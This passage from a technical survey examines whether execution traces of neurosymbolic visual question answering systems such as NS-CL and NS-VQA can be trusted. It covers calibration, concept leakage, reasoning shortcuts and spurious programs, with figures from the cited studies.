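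van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied that this experiment avoids the difficult case, because its examples leave only one way to read the digits. They used a task in which the answer is 1 if two digits, each 0 or 1, are different. A model that calls every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0 gets all the answers right, so the training data can't reveal which reading is correct. In 20 training runs, the model with separate probabilities always learned to give the right answers, but in 11 of them it had the digits the wrong way round, with high confidence.

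That model cannot represent uncertainty about the digits. If it gave each one a probability of 0.5, every combination would get 0.25, and it could no longer determine whether the digits differed. A network with four outputs and a different loss function split the probability equally between the two possible readings and still got the answers right.

For someone reading a trace, the 2025 result matters more than the argument about loss functions, because a concept learned only from answers can have a probability near 1 and still be wrong. But the result applies only to systems that assume independence. Marra and colleagues stress that this assumption is a modelling choice, and that other neurosymbolic systems represent dependent concepts directly. They add that even DeepProbLog, a logic language built on independent random choices, can express dependence through shared causes. Van Krieken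 and colleagues agree that the language can do this, but say that people rarely add the extra variables it requires.

Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, so representing every combination takes far more resources than storing one probability per fact. A less demanding option is to average several models that each treat the facts as independent. The average can still represent dependence between facts, but this requires training and running every model.

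### Does 0.8 mean 80%?

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the objects it calls red with a probability of 0.8 are red. Mao and colleagues report an accuracy of about 99% for NS-CL's object concepts, but this doesn't show that its probabilities are calibrated, because accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability. For example, a classifier that always gave the right option a probability of 0.51 would be perfectly accurate but badly calibrated.

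NS-CL's probabilities also depend on two scaling constants. With the illustrative constants used earlier, 0.5 and 0.1, a similarity of 0.72 between an object and the concept "red" became a probability of 0.90. Doubling the second constant would lower this to 0.75. The objects would still rank in the same order, but every later sum would change.

∇-FOL adjusts its masks with a network called a calibrator. This network models how a mask's values are distributed when a phrase is true of an object and when it is false, then uses both distributions to compute the probability that the phrase is true, given the mask's value. In principle, this calibrates the masks. But Amizadeh and colleagues trained the calibrator on answers, with perception frozen, so it learned whatever adjustments produced correct answers, which may or may not make the individual masks better calibrated.

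| Measure (%) | Without calibrator | With calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 51.45 | 54.76 |
| Accuracy, two possible answers | 64.65 | 71.99 |
| Accuracy, open questions | 41.22 | 41.22 |
| Consistency, all questions | 87.22 | 84.48 |

The whole gain came from questions with two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". Consistency, which measures whether the system's answers to logically related questions agree, fell by almost three points. Amizadeh and colleagues expected the drop, since the system no longer follows logic alone.

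The gain came from the questions they classed as hard, where the calibrator added about 5.3 points. It lost about 2.0 points on the easy ones. On questions with only two answers, the calibrator changed wrong answers much more often than right ones. Accuracy on the hard two-answer questions rose from 4.42% to 37.82%, while the error rate on the easy ones rose only from 2.21% to 9.20%. Changing answers at random could also improve accuracy on the hard ones, because changing a wrong answer to a two-answer question always makes it right. But random changes would affect right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

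The adjusted masks still don't reflect perception alone, but printing each mask before and after the adjustment would easily solve that problem. The calibrator setting that turned 0.40 into 0.73 in the earlier example raises 0.02 only to 0.08, which supports Amizadeh and colleagues' point that the calibrator won't add an object that has almost no visual evidence.

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) replaces the single prediction with a set of possible values, so the trace might list an object's colour as "red or brown". The method, conformal prediction, uses a separate collection of labelled examples to make the sets large enough to include the right value in, say, 90% of cases. This guarantee holds only if new pictures resemble the labelled ones, and the 90% is an average, so the rate can be lower for some kinds of object.

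### More than one program

The parser can be uncertain too, and a trace normally shows only one program. Consider the question "Is there a cube behind the sphere that is red?" for a picture of a red cube behind a blue sphere. A parser might divide its probability among three programs:

| What the program looks for | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A red cube behind the sphere | 0.40 | yes |
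| A cube behind a red sphere | 0.35 | no |
| A red cube in front of the sphere | 0.25 | no |

The most likely program returns "yes", but the programs that return "no" have a total probability of 0.60. If the system averages over programs, it answers "no", and the trace of the most likely program explains an answer the system didn't give. If the system runs only the most likely program, the trace explains its answer but doesn't show that the parser gave most of the probability to programs that return "no". Listing the top few programs with their probabilities and answers would help in both cases.

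Vedantam and colleagues treat the program as a random variable and average over sampled programs during training. With gold programs for only 1,000 CLEVR questions, their parser produced exactly the right program 93.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for an earlier method. They also sampled programs that would lead to the answer "yes" for one picture and got several different ones, so even a correct answer is weak evidence of which program produced it.

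In Vedantam and colleagues' model, the answer depends on the question only through the program. They contrast this with a 2017 module network by Hu and colleagues that scored 96.19% on a small set of questions about coloured shapes without any gold programs. According to Vedantam and colleagues, that network's modules received information about the question through attention to its words, so the program did not have to account for the answer. The values passed between operations can carry extra information in a similar way.

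### What a probability can carry besides its label

Most research on this problem, called *leakage*, concerns *concept bottleneck models*. These models first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then use only those predictions to choose a label, such as the species. Like a trace, the predicted concepts are supposed to explain the result.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with concepts chosen to be useless for the task. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". A model that used only these values would be right 50% of the time, but theirs was right 69% of the time.

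They had trained the concept predictor first, without reference to odd and even, so its training did not reward encoding the answer. But a score for "is a 4" also reflects how much a digit looks like a 4, which varies from digit to digit. The scores roughly followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. A person would read scores of 0.01 and 0.03 both as "no", but the network that chose the label could learn to treat them differently.

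Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts lacks something the task needs. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues set the label to "yes" if at least two of three unrelated numbers were positive, but gave the model concepts for only two of the numbers. They measured how often the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The correct values of the two concepts allow a result of at most 0.875, because half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases have one positive and one negative concept and can't be told apart. The model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third number.

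Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a way to measure the excess:

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

Here ĉ is the model's value for a concept, c is the correct value and y is the label. I(ĉ; y) measures how much information ĉ contains about y, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about y, so the result lies between 0 and 1. In the experiment without 4s and 5s, c never changes, so it contains no information about y, and any information ĉ contains about y counts as leakage.

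They also showed why accuracy is a poor guide. Two of their models, trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, got every concept and every label right when they used their own predictions. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the correct values, one model still got every label right, but the other's label accuracy dropped by about 67 percentage points.

A trace can leave out differences between probabilities that later stages use. For example, a model might give "red" a value of 0.95 for cubes and 0.75 for spheres. Both count as red, but the next stage can use the difference to tell the shapes apart, and replacing both values with 1 removes it. If a program executor relied on such differences, correcting a line of its trace could make a right answer wrong even though every operation worked properly.

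*Measuring What Matters* (2026) later reported leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a version with probabilistic concepts and 0.002 for a third design. These figures need some care because each comes from a single training run. The third design also predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts leak very little but also do little to explain the label.

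*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ran two tests on a model that lets concepts depend on one another, as critics of the independence assumption recommend, and found no sign of extra leakage. A model that used continuous concept scores learned without human labels did leak strongly.

### When a fixed executor helps

In a concept bottleneck model, the part that chooses the label is usually a trained network, which can learn to use small differences between scores. NS-CL's executor can't learn to do this because its formulas have no learned parameters. If a program counts the 4s in a picture, scores of 0.01 and 0.03 add almost nothing to the total, even if they contain other information about the digits.

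NS-CL's perception module also never receives the question. A concept bottleneck model has one task, so training can tailor its scores to that task, but NS-CL uses the same value for "red" in every question about a picture. Extra information in that value that helped answer one question would often interfere with answering another. Both protections weaken when a system adds learned parts that depend on the question, such as ∇-FOL's calibrator, or gives a module direct access to visual features, as in the flexible count module that Subramanian and colleagues tested.

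Perception can still adapt to fixed formulas. Suppose a picture shows one dog, the detector draws two boxes around it, and count adds up the mask. Training on the correct answer, 1, will push the two values towards 0.5 each, although both boxes clearly contain a dog. Each 0.5 is then half of the dog's contribution to the count, and it reflects the number of boxes. NS-CL could in principle learn to do this, because its description of each object includes features of the whole picture.

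When Parisini and colleagues gave concept bottleneck models a final stage too simple for the task, leakage similarly increased in seven of the nine types of model they compared. It also increased in 14 of 15 when they removed concepts that the task needed. Their final stages still had learned weights, so the results don't transfer directly to NS-CL, but they suggest that a formula or vocabulary that doesn't fit the questions will distort the concepts. Training with more emphasis on concept labels generally reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it.

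NS-VQA avoids this route altogether, because its perception never learns from answers and its executor receives no probabilities.

### Removing the probabilities, or keeping several readings

Switching NS-CL to hard execution after training makes each set in its trace definite, so an object is either in the set or not. Havasi and colleagues proposed a similar change to concept bottleneck models in 2022. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes their change as an ad hoc way of restricting the information that gets through. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that it doesn't fully solve the problem, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image.

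Hard execution also discards legitimate uncertainty, and it can fail on values that training has adapted to soft formulas. If both boxes around the dog have a value of exactly 0.5, they count as two dogs or none, depending on how the system treats ties. A useful check is to run the program with both hard and soft execution and flag any question on which the answers differ.

When the named concepts carry extra information because other concepts are missing, a designer can add a channel that passes this information directly from the image to the final stage, so the named concepts don't have to carry it. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that such a bypass also lets information influence the prediction directly, and a trace that lists only the named concepts would leave it out.

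*A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) takes an approach between a single reading of the scene and a mask of probabilities. Its system keeps every description of an object that scores above a threshold, such as "large red metal cylinder" and "large blue metal cylinder". Each description carries a penalty based on the logarithm of its score, and a logic solver picks the combination with the smallest total penalty that gives an answer to the question. Apart from a cap on the penalties, this is the same as picking the combination with the highest product of scores, so it still treats the objects as independent. But the final trace describes one definite scene, and its steps follow from that scene.

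Eiter and colleagues tested the system on 15,000 CLEVR questions with gold programs and a poorly trained detector. NeurASP, an older system, considers all 96 possible descriptions of every object.

| Method | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 64.39 | 17.60 | 18.01 | 84 |
| Several readings | 84.09 | 13.52 | 2.39 | 154 |
| NeurASP | 86.09 | 13.88 | 0.03 | 9,149 |

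Most of the improvement came from questions that had previously received no answer, though the share of wrong answers fell too. With a well-trained detector, accuracy was about 97% either way. The threshold also affects speed. When Eiter and colleagues relaxed it one step further with the poor detector, the time rose from 154 to 3,656 seconds.

Keeping several readings also lets the question influence how the system describes the scene. In Eiter and colleagues' example, a picture contains one red cylinder, but the detector assigns a higher probability to blue. When asked for the shape of the red object, the system has to treat the cylinder as red to give any answer, and it correctly returns "cylinder". If asked for the shape of the blue object, it could treat the cylinder as blue by the same rule and again return "cylinder". Each trace would look sound on its own, but the two would disagree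 about the object's colour.

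## Can a right answer rest on concepts that mean something else?

Someone who compares the two traces of the cylinder can see that its colour has changed. A model that always called red objects "blue" and blue objects "red" would be harder to catch, because its traces would be consistent. If none of its questions depended on which colour was which, its answers would also be right. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. The program, the rules and every training answer are right, but the model's concepts don't have their intended meaning.

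### Eight colours and 40,320 ways to name them

Suppose a model learns CLEVR's eight colours only from questions about whether two objects have the same colour. If we shuffle the colour names, two red objects may both become "cyan", but they still match, and a red object still differs from a green one, so every answer stays the same. All 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the eight names to the eight colours therefore fit the training answers equally well.

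Gaps in the training questions allow more labellings. If no question compares a red object with a brown one, the model can also use one name for both colours, which doubles the number of labellings to 80,640.

Questions that name a colour remove this freedom. Asking "How many red objects are there?" about enough pictures ties the name "red" to the right colour and leaves 7! = 5,040 ways to name the other seven. Once such questions have settled seven names, only one name is left for the eighth colour.

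If a model has swapped red and blue and we ask it whether two red spheres have the same colour, its trace is "blue", "blue", "yes". If we run the program again on the gold scene, the answer is still "yes". If we change one "blue" to "green", the answer becomes "no", as it should. The trace is faithful because the recorded colours cause the answer. It is also incorrect, but people will notice only if they look at the picture, which they have no reason to do when the answer is right.

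The problem would take a slightly different form in NS-CL, because the same-colour operation, as Mao and colleagues define it, compares the two objects' colour vectors without using colour names. Training on same-colour questions alone would teach NS-CL to tell colours apart but would never adjust its vector for "red", so any colour names in its traces would be arbitrary.

### A definition and a count

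Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave reasoning shortcuts a formal definition. They consider systems in which a neural network predicts concepts C from an input X, and fixed rules turn the concepts into an answer. Training supplies the right answers but not the true concepts, G. A network p has learned a reasoning shortcut if

L(p) = max L(p′) and p(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X)

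Here L(p) is the average log probability the system gives the right answers in the training set, and the maximum is over every network p′ that training could produce. The distribution p* gives the true concepts for each input. So the network fits the training answers as well as any network could, but its concepts differ from the true ones.

The first condition separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. If a model gets sums wrong because it misreads some digits, better training might correct it. A shortcut gives the right answer on every training example, so training on those answers has no errors to correct.

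Marconato and colleagues also showed how to count the solutions, assuming that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. Let α be a relabelling, which turns each true combination of concepts g into the combination the model reports, and let β be the rules. The number of solutions is the number of relabellings α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training set

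The correct labelling always satisfies this condition, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the count.

The standard example is digit addition, where a model sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) imagine a training set with just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, in their introduction to the subject, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. The model can read 4 and 5 as any two digits that add up to 9, which gives ten possibilities, and 3 and 2 as any two that add up to 5, which gives six. So 60 labellings fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. Adding 4 + 4 = 8 to the training set would force the model to read 4 correctly, and therefore 5 as well.

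This calculation assumes that the network reads each digit separately. If it reads both together, even training on all 100 pairs of digits doesn't guarantee that it reads them correctly. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that reads every pair with a sum of 10 as 8 and 2. By the formula above, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ labellings of the 100 pairs would produce only correct sums. If the network reads each digit separately, only one labelling does, because the sums of the doubles (0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on) determine every digit.

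Marconato and colleagues tested this with three systems. DeepProbLog computes the probability of an answer from the probabilities of the concepts. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, and Semantic Loss penalises a network for predictions that break the rules. The researchers trained each system on all the pairs until 30 models fitted the data almost perfectly. When the networks read both digits together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and all the Logic Tensor Networks learned a shortcut, but none did when the networks read the digits separately.

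This is encouraging for NS-VQA and NS-CL, which describe one object at a time. But NS-CL does not fully separate the objects, because its description of each one also includes features of the whole image.

### Right answers, wrong digits

Reading the digits separately is no longer enough when the training set leaves out some combinations. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues used only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can then swap the even and odd digits. For example, it can read 4 as 9 and 8 as 3, because 4 + 8 and 9 + 3 both equal 12.

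The table gives F1 scores for the sums and then for the digits, as percentages averaged over ten runs. "Balanced use" means training also encouraged the network to use all ten digit labels about equally often. "Reconstruction" means the network had to redraw the input from its concepts and a separate description of the handwriting style.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
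|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Balanced use | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Balanced use and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Logic Tensor Networks scored about 98% on the sums whether they recognised almost none of the digits or nearly all of them, so sum accuracy alone could not distinguish these models. The Semantic Loss models never learned reliable concepts, probably because a separate neural layer predicts the sum, so training on correct sums does less to teach the model to recognise the digits.

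The problem also occurs beyond handwritten digits. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) tested whether DeepProbLog could tell if pictures of coloured shapes followed the same pattern. A pattern in either the colours or the shapes could be enough, which makes the two easy to confuse. DeepProbLog's F1 score was 0.87 for the answers and 0.25 for the concepts.

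Marconato and colleagues also used real dashcam images. The model had to predict which of four driving actions were permissible, using 21 yes-or-no concepts such as whether there was a red light. DeepProbLog's F1 score was 71.4% for the actions and 39.4% for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%, so someone choosing between the two versions by action score would pick the one with worse concepts.

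Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 39.4% and 100%. A network trained directly on concept labels reached just 60.3%, so many concepts were hard to recognise, and some of the annotations were poor.

In this task a model can mistake pedestrians for red lights, since it has to stop for both. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 introduction that such a model would correctly stop for a pedestrian, but its explanation would be a red light. If an engineer then reused its concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at pedestrians. Bortolotti and colleagues tried the ambulance rules on computer-rendered traffic scenes. DeepProbLog's F1 score for the actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and Logic Tensor Networks' fell from 0.82 to 0.72.

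A model can also satisfy a rule by never meeting its condition. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, replaced the label "6" in a set of handwritten digits with the rule that a digit is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A model trained with Semantic Loss learned never to classify an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it satisfied the rule every time but recognised none of the sixes. A trace would show that the rule held, but not that the model had learned nothing from it. The rule was still useful to DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, which recognised 97.7% of the sixes.

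### What each remedy changes

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. Changing the architecture to process each digit separately prevents the model from reading digits differently in every combination, but it still allows consistent misreadings, such as swapping even and odd digits.

Concept labels rule out every relabelling that disagrees with them. In theory, a model may need very few. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) counted 35 shortcuts for the even-and-odd task and removed them all by fixing the labels of two digits. For the eight colours, their general bounds put the number of correct names someone would have to ask for between six and eight, and the exact number is seven.

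In the experiment, however, concept labels alone left DeepProbLog with a digit score of 0.1%. The count covers only solutions that fit the data perfectly, and training doesn't necessarily reach one of them. DeepProbLog's score of 84.9% on the sums suggests that it didn't reach one.

Learning several tasks at once also removes shortcuts, because a relabelling has to work for all of them. If two digits add up to 4, they could be 0 and 4, 1 and 3, or 2 and 2. If their product is 3, they must be 1 and 3. Marconato and colleagues tried this on a very small training set with three pairs of digits:

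| DeepProbLog trained on | F1 for answers (%) | F1 for digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Products only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |

A product can be right even when one of its digits is wrong, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained models on several arithmetic tasks and found 94 cases in which wrong digits gave the right answer, all involving a product of 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as 0 had, every such case involved 7 instead.

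Random misreadings of the digits could account for most of these cases, without any systematic misunderstanding. Xu calculated that random misreadings at the models' observed error rates would produce 6.2 such cases per training run, compared with the 9.4 observed. The rule explains where the errors went unnoticed, and only about a third of the cases need further explanation.

More data can remove shortcuts without helping every system. Takemura and Inoue began with four sums, 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which fix the readings of 0 and 1 but leave three possible readings of the other digits. They then added 0 + 2 = 2, which fixes the reading of 2 and therefore those of 3 and 4. The last column of the table also includes 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. Their own system, MatLP, encodes the rules as matrices.

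| Digit accuracy (%) | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| MatLP | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Takemura and Inoue conclude that the lower three systems have difficulty escaping their initial shortcuts. By the formal definition, though, no shortcut is left once the training set includes 0 + 2, so a model that reads each digit separately and gets nearly all of them wrong can't also infer the right sums. The later failures therefore look like failures to fit the training data, which checking the sums would reveal.

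Reconstruction penalizes a network for giving two different things the same label, because the label then doesn't determine which one to redraw. But it works equally well whatever the labels are called. A model that calls every red object "blue" can learn to draw "blue" objects in red, so reconstruction allows all 40,320 ways of naming the eight colours. In the even-and-odd task, 34 of the 35 shortcuts use one label for two different digits, and reconstruction should rule them out. The remaining shortcut completely swaps the even and odd digits, which is enough to explain why reconstruction alone didn't help in the experiment.

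An *ensemble*, a group of models trained for the same task, can warn users about a shortcut without removing it. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a model should be uncertain among concepts that the data can't tell apart, and mentions ensembles trained for diversity as one way to do this. Each member has to get the answers right, but training encourages the members to assign concepts differently. In the eight-colour example, an ideal ensemble would give a red object each colour name with a probability of 1/8, while every member would still classify two red objects as matching. The trace would then show that the colour names were arbitrary. This works only if the members differ, because five models with the same wrong labelling would agree.

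*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds background knowledge about the concepts to the training objective, as a preference rather than a strict rule. This knowledge can separate two concepts only if it applies to them differently. For example, a preference that applied equally to red and blue would leave the names interchangeable.

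### Checking for shortcuts before training

Whether a task allows shortcuts depends on its rules and training data, so a designer can check for them before training a model. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program that counts the possible solutions. For three yes-or-no concepts and the rule "all three are true", it finds six, which matches the six orders in which a model could arrange the concepts. If the rule asks whether an odd number of them are true, there are 24 solutions, because the model can also swap true and false for any two concepts without changing the answer. Both counts use a training set with every combination of concept values. With a single training example, the count for the odd-number rule rises to 192.

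Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is *coNP-complete*, so no fast method works for every task unless a large class of problems that computer scientists consider hard turns out to be easy. Anyone who finds a shortcut can verify it quickly by applying the rules to the relabelled concepts, but a program may have to rule out an enormous number of relabellings to show that none exists. They also proved that it is *NP-hard* to find the fewest concept labels to add from a given list to remove every shortcut, which means this is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

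These results concern the worst case. On eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 concepts, Takemura and colleagues' search took about half a second or less. But the largest tasks had so many shortcuts that the search stopped after finding 10,000, and shortcuts are easy to find when there are that many. The search ruled out all shortcuts that give each concept its own label on only two tasks, which were both small, with four and five concepts.

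In the same paper, Takemura and colleagues tested a simple repair method that finds a shortcut, supplies the correct label for one concept the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats. For the dashcam task, the method finished only after it had labelled all 21 concepts. For the rendered traffic scenes, it had not finished after 100 rounds. These two results may be too pessimistic, because the researchers used only two to eight made-up examples for each non-arithmetic task, and a full training set could leave fewer shortcuts.

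The benchmark closest to CLEVR is CLE4EVR, in which the model must decide whether a picture contains two objects of the same colour and shape. Bortolotti and colleagues write that if the training set covers all colours and shapes, the only shortcuts assign one object's attributes to another. Their rule seems to allow other shortcuts too, because shuffling the colour names or the shape names changes no answer, as with the same-colour questions. With ten colours and ten shapes, this alone gives 10! × 10! labellings, or about 13 trillion.

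Takemura and colleagues analysed such renamings as if all concepts took their values from one shared list, but colours and shapes have separate lists. Xu showed that combining the lists in the most direct way gives a misleading result for CLE4EVR. With the lists combined, no renaming appears to turn one solution into the other for 90.91% of the pairs, but with separate lists a renaming does so for every pair. The proofs about how hard shortcuts are to detect and repair don't depend on this analysis.

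If a check shows that a task has no shortcuts and the model gets every training answer right, its concepts must also be right on the training examples, provided the check's assumptions hold. A failed check is less informative, because the model may still have learned the intended concepts. To find out, someone has to compare the concepts in its traces with labelled pictures.

### Does CLEVR leave any room?

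CLEVR's questions leave concepts much less freedom to mean something else than questions about matching colours or driving actions do. They name colours, shapes, materials and sizes, and the answers often do too. The answer "cube" to "What is the shape of the red object?" is almost a label for that object. In its first stage of training, NS-CL received five short questions for each picture, many of them of this kind. CLEVR's other question templates use the same concepts in different programs, which works much like training on several tasks at once.

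NS-CL's accuracy of about 99% on object properties supports this argument. Mao and colleagues also tested each kind of concept with simple counting questions, such as how many objects were red. NS-CL scored 99.0% for colours, 98.7% for materials, 98.1% for shapes and 99.1% for sizes. If it had swapped two common colours, its colour score would have been much lower.

NS-CL's perception module was pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, which might have helped it find the right concepts. When Mao and colleagues trained it without pretraining, its accuracy in classifying shapes fell from 98.7% to 97.5%, and its accuracy on the other properties hardly changed. So the questions and answers, together with the detector that located objects, were enough to teach NS-CL nearly all the intended properties.

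NS-CL had trouble learning spatial relations because CLEVR's own questions test them less directly, with a filter after every relate operation. Suppose a question is about the cube to the left of a sphere, in a picture with two cubes and three cylinders. NS-CL has to tell which cube is on the left, but the filter removes the cylinders whatever relate returned for them. Mistakes about the cylinders don't affect the answer, so training on this question doesn't correct them. Questions about cylinders can, but NS-CL still learns less about "left" from each question. The questions that Mao and colleagues added avoid this problem by counting every object that relate returns.

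Naming the concepts isn't enough if the pictures leave out important combinations, such as red cubes. The shape classifier that learned colour is an example. The 99% figure therefore applies to pictures that mix shapes and colours freely, as CLEVR's do.

A scene description can also contain ordinary errors. Describing a picture with ten objects requires 40 judgements, covering the colour, shape, material and size of each object. If each judgement is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 40 will be right in only about two pictures out of three. Most questions use just a few of these judgements, so the answers can be more reliable than the complete description.

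CLEVR has only 15 object concepts, and its generator can produce any number of questions about each. GQA has 2,690, and some will appear in few questions, or mostly alongside the same other objects, so a model that learns from answers has less evidence about what those concepts' names mean. The model's average concept accuracy could be high even if it had learned the wrong meaning for a rare concept, so someone who relies on a trace that mentions that concept needs to know the model's accuracy on it.

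## Can a wrong program give the right answer?

A *spurious program* doesn't express the question but returns the right answer on a particular input. The error is in the program, while perception describes the picture correctly. In a shortcut, the program is correct but the concepts it uses have the wrong meanings.

Mao and colleagues give the example of two programs, one that looks for a red object to the left of the sphere and one that looks for a red object to the left of the cube. If a single red object is to the left of both, the programs select the same object and give the same answer to any question about its size or material. If the cube were instead to the left of the red object, the second program would find nothing.

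The second program's trace can be faithful, and every value in it can match the picture, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the question.

### Different programs with the same meaning

A program can differ from the gold program and still be correct. For the question "Is the cube the same colour as the sphere?", one program finds the cube and the sphere and compares their colours. Another finds everything of the cube's colour, keeps only the spheres, and checks whether any are left. Mao and colleagues treat these as equivalent, which they are if the picture has exactly one cube and one sphere. With two spheres, the first program would stop with an ambiguous-reference message, while the second would still answer.

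Under soft execution, the two programs can give different answers even when the scene contains one cube and one sphere. Suppose the perception module identifies the cube with certainty, but assigns a probability of 0.4 to the sphere being a sphere and 0.9 to the two colours matching. In the first program, the unique operation puts nearly all the weight on the sphere, because the other object is clearly a cube, and NS-CL's formulas return about 0.90, or "yes". The second program takes the smaller of 0.9 and 0.4 when it filters for spheres, so it returns 0.4, or "no".

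Equivalent programs make it hard to measure how often a parser is right. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) reports 95.1% for its best version, counting a program as correct only if it matches the gold program character for character. This measure marks equivalent programs as wrong, so the true figure may be higher. Mao and colleagues instead ran NS-CL's programs on gold scenes and checked the answers, and got more than 99.9%. But this method accepts a spurious program whenever it happens to give the right answer on the scene it runs on.

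### Why training on answers rewards wrong programs

Rewarding the parser only for correct answers, as NS-VQA and NS-CL do, also rewards spurious programs. The risk is greatest for yes-or-no questions, where a program unrelated to the question may be right half the time.

In the stage of training where NS-CL searches through every valid program for a question, it could simply treat all the successful ones as correct and minimise the sum of −log P(p), where P(p) is the probability the parser gives to program p. Mao and colleagues warn against this and multiply each term by the program's current probability:

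loss = Σ P(p) × (−log P(p))

The first P(p) is a fixed weight, so training doesn't adjust it directly. For example, suppose the correct program is right on every scene and a spurious one is right on 60% of them. Without the weights, training would give them probabilities in the ratio 1 to 0.6, so the parser would still choose the spurious program 37.5% of the time. With the weights, the best solution gives the correct program all the probability.

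The parser may take a long time to get there. If we treat it as choosing directly among whole programs, each training step changes a program's score, from which softmax computes its probability, in proportion to

P(p) × (q(p) − J)

where q(p) is the share of scenes on which the program is right and J is the parser's overall success rate. Say the parser starts with a probability of 0.05 for the correct program and 0.40 for the spurious one, and its other programs are always wrong. J is then 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.6, or 0.29. The correct program's score rises by 0.05 × 0.71, or about 0.036, and the spurious program's by 0.40 × 0.31, or about 0.124. So the spurious program gains faster at first, and its score starts to fall only when the parser's success rate passes 60%. This is one reason why a few annotated programs at the start can help so much, as they did for NS-VQA.

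The method depends on variety in the scenes. Mao and colleagues write that, given a large enough set of scenes, one wrong answer is enough to expose a program as spurious. But some spurious programs never fail in training. In the version of CLEVR where cubes are never red, a program that counts red spheres and red cylinders always gives the right number of red objects. It would fail only on pictures from the version with swapped colors, where cubes can be red.

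NS-CL also guards against wrong programs by limiting its parser to concepts that appear in the question. The parser could confuse "left of the sphere" with "left of the cube" only if the question mentioned both shapes.

### Long wrong programs in an earlier system

Yi and colleagues compared NS-VQA's programs with those of IEP, a 2017 system from the team that made CLEVR. IEP also translates questions into programs, but it runs them with learned neural modules. In the paper's examples, IEP often reached the right answer through a long program that didn't match the question.

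IEP began to recover the true programs only after training on more than 1,000 annotated programs, and with 9,000 it recovered about half. NS-VQA recovered 88% of the true programs with 500 annotated programs and nearly all with 9,000.

The executor probably explains part of the difference. Modules trained together with the parser can adapt so that a wrong program still works, as when the find module in Subramanian and colleagues' network took over the work of filter. NS-VQA's Python functions can't adapt, so a wrong program gets the right answer only if its steps happen to produce it, or if the program fails to run and the random guess is correct.

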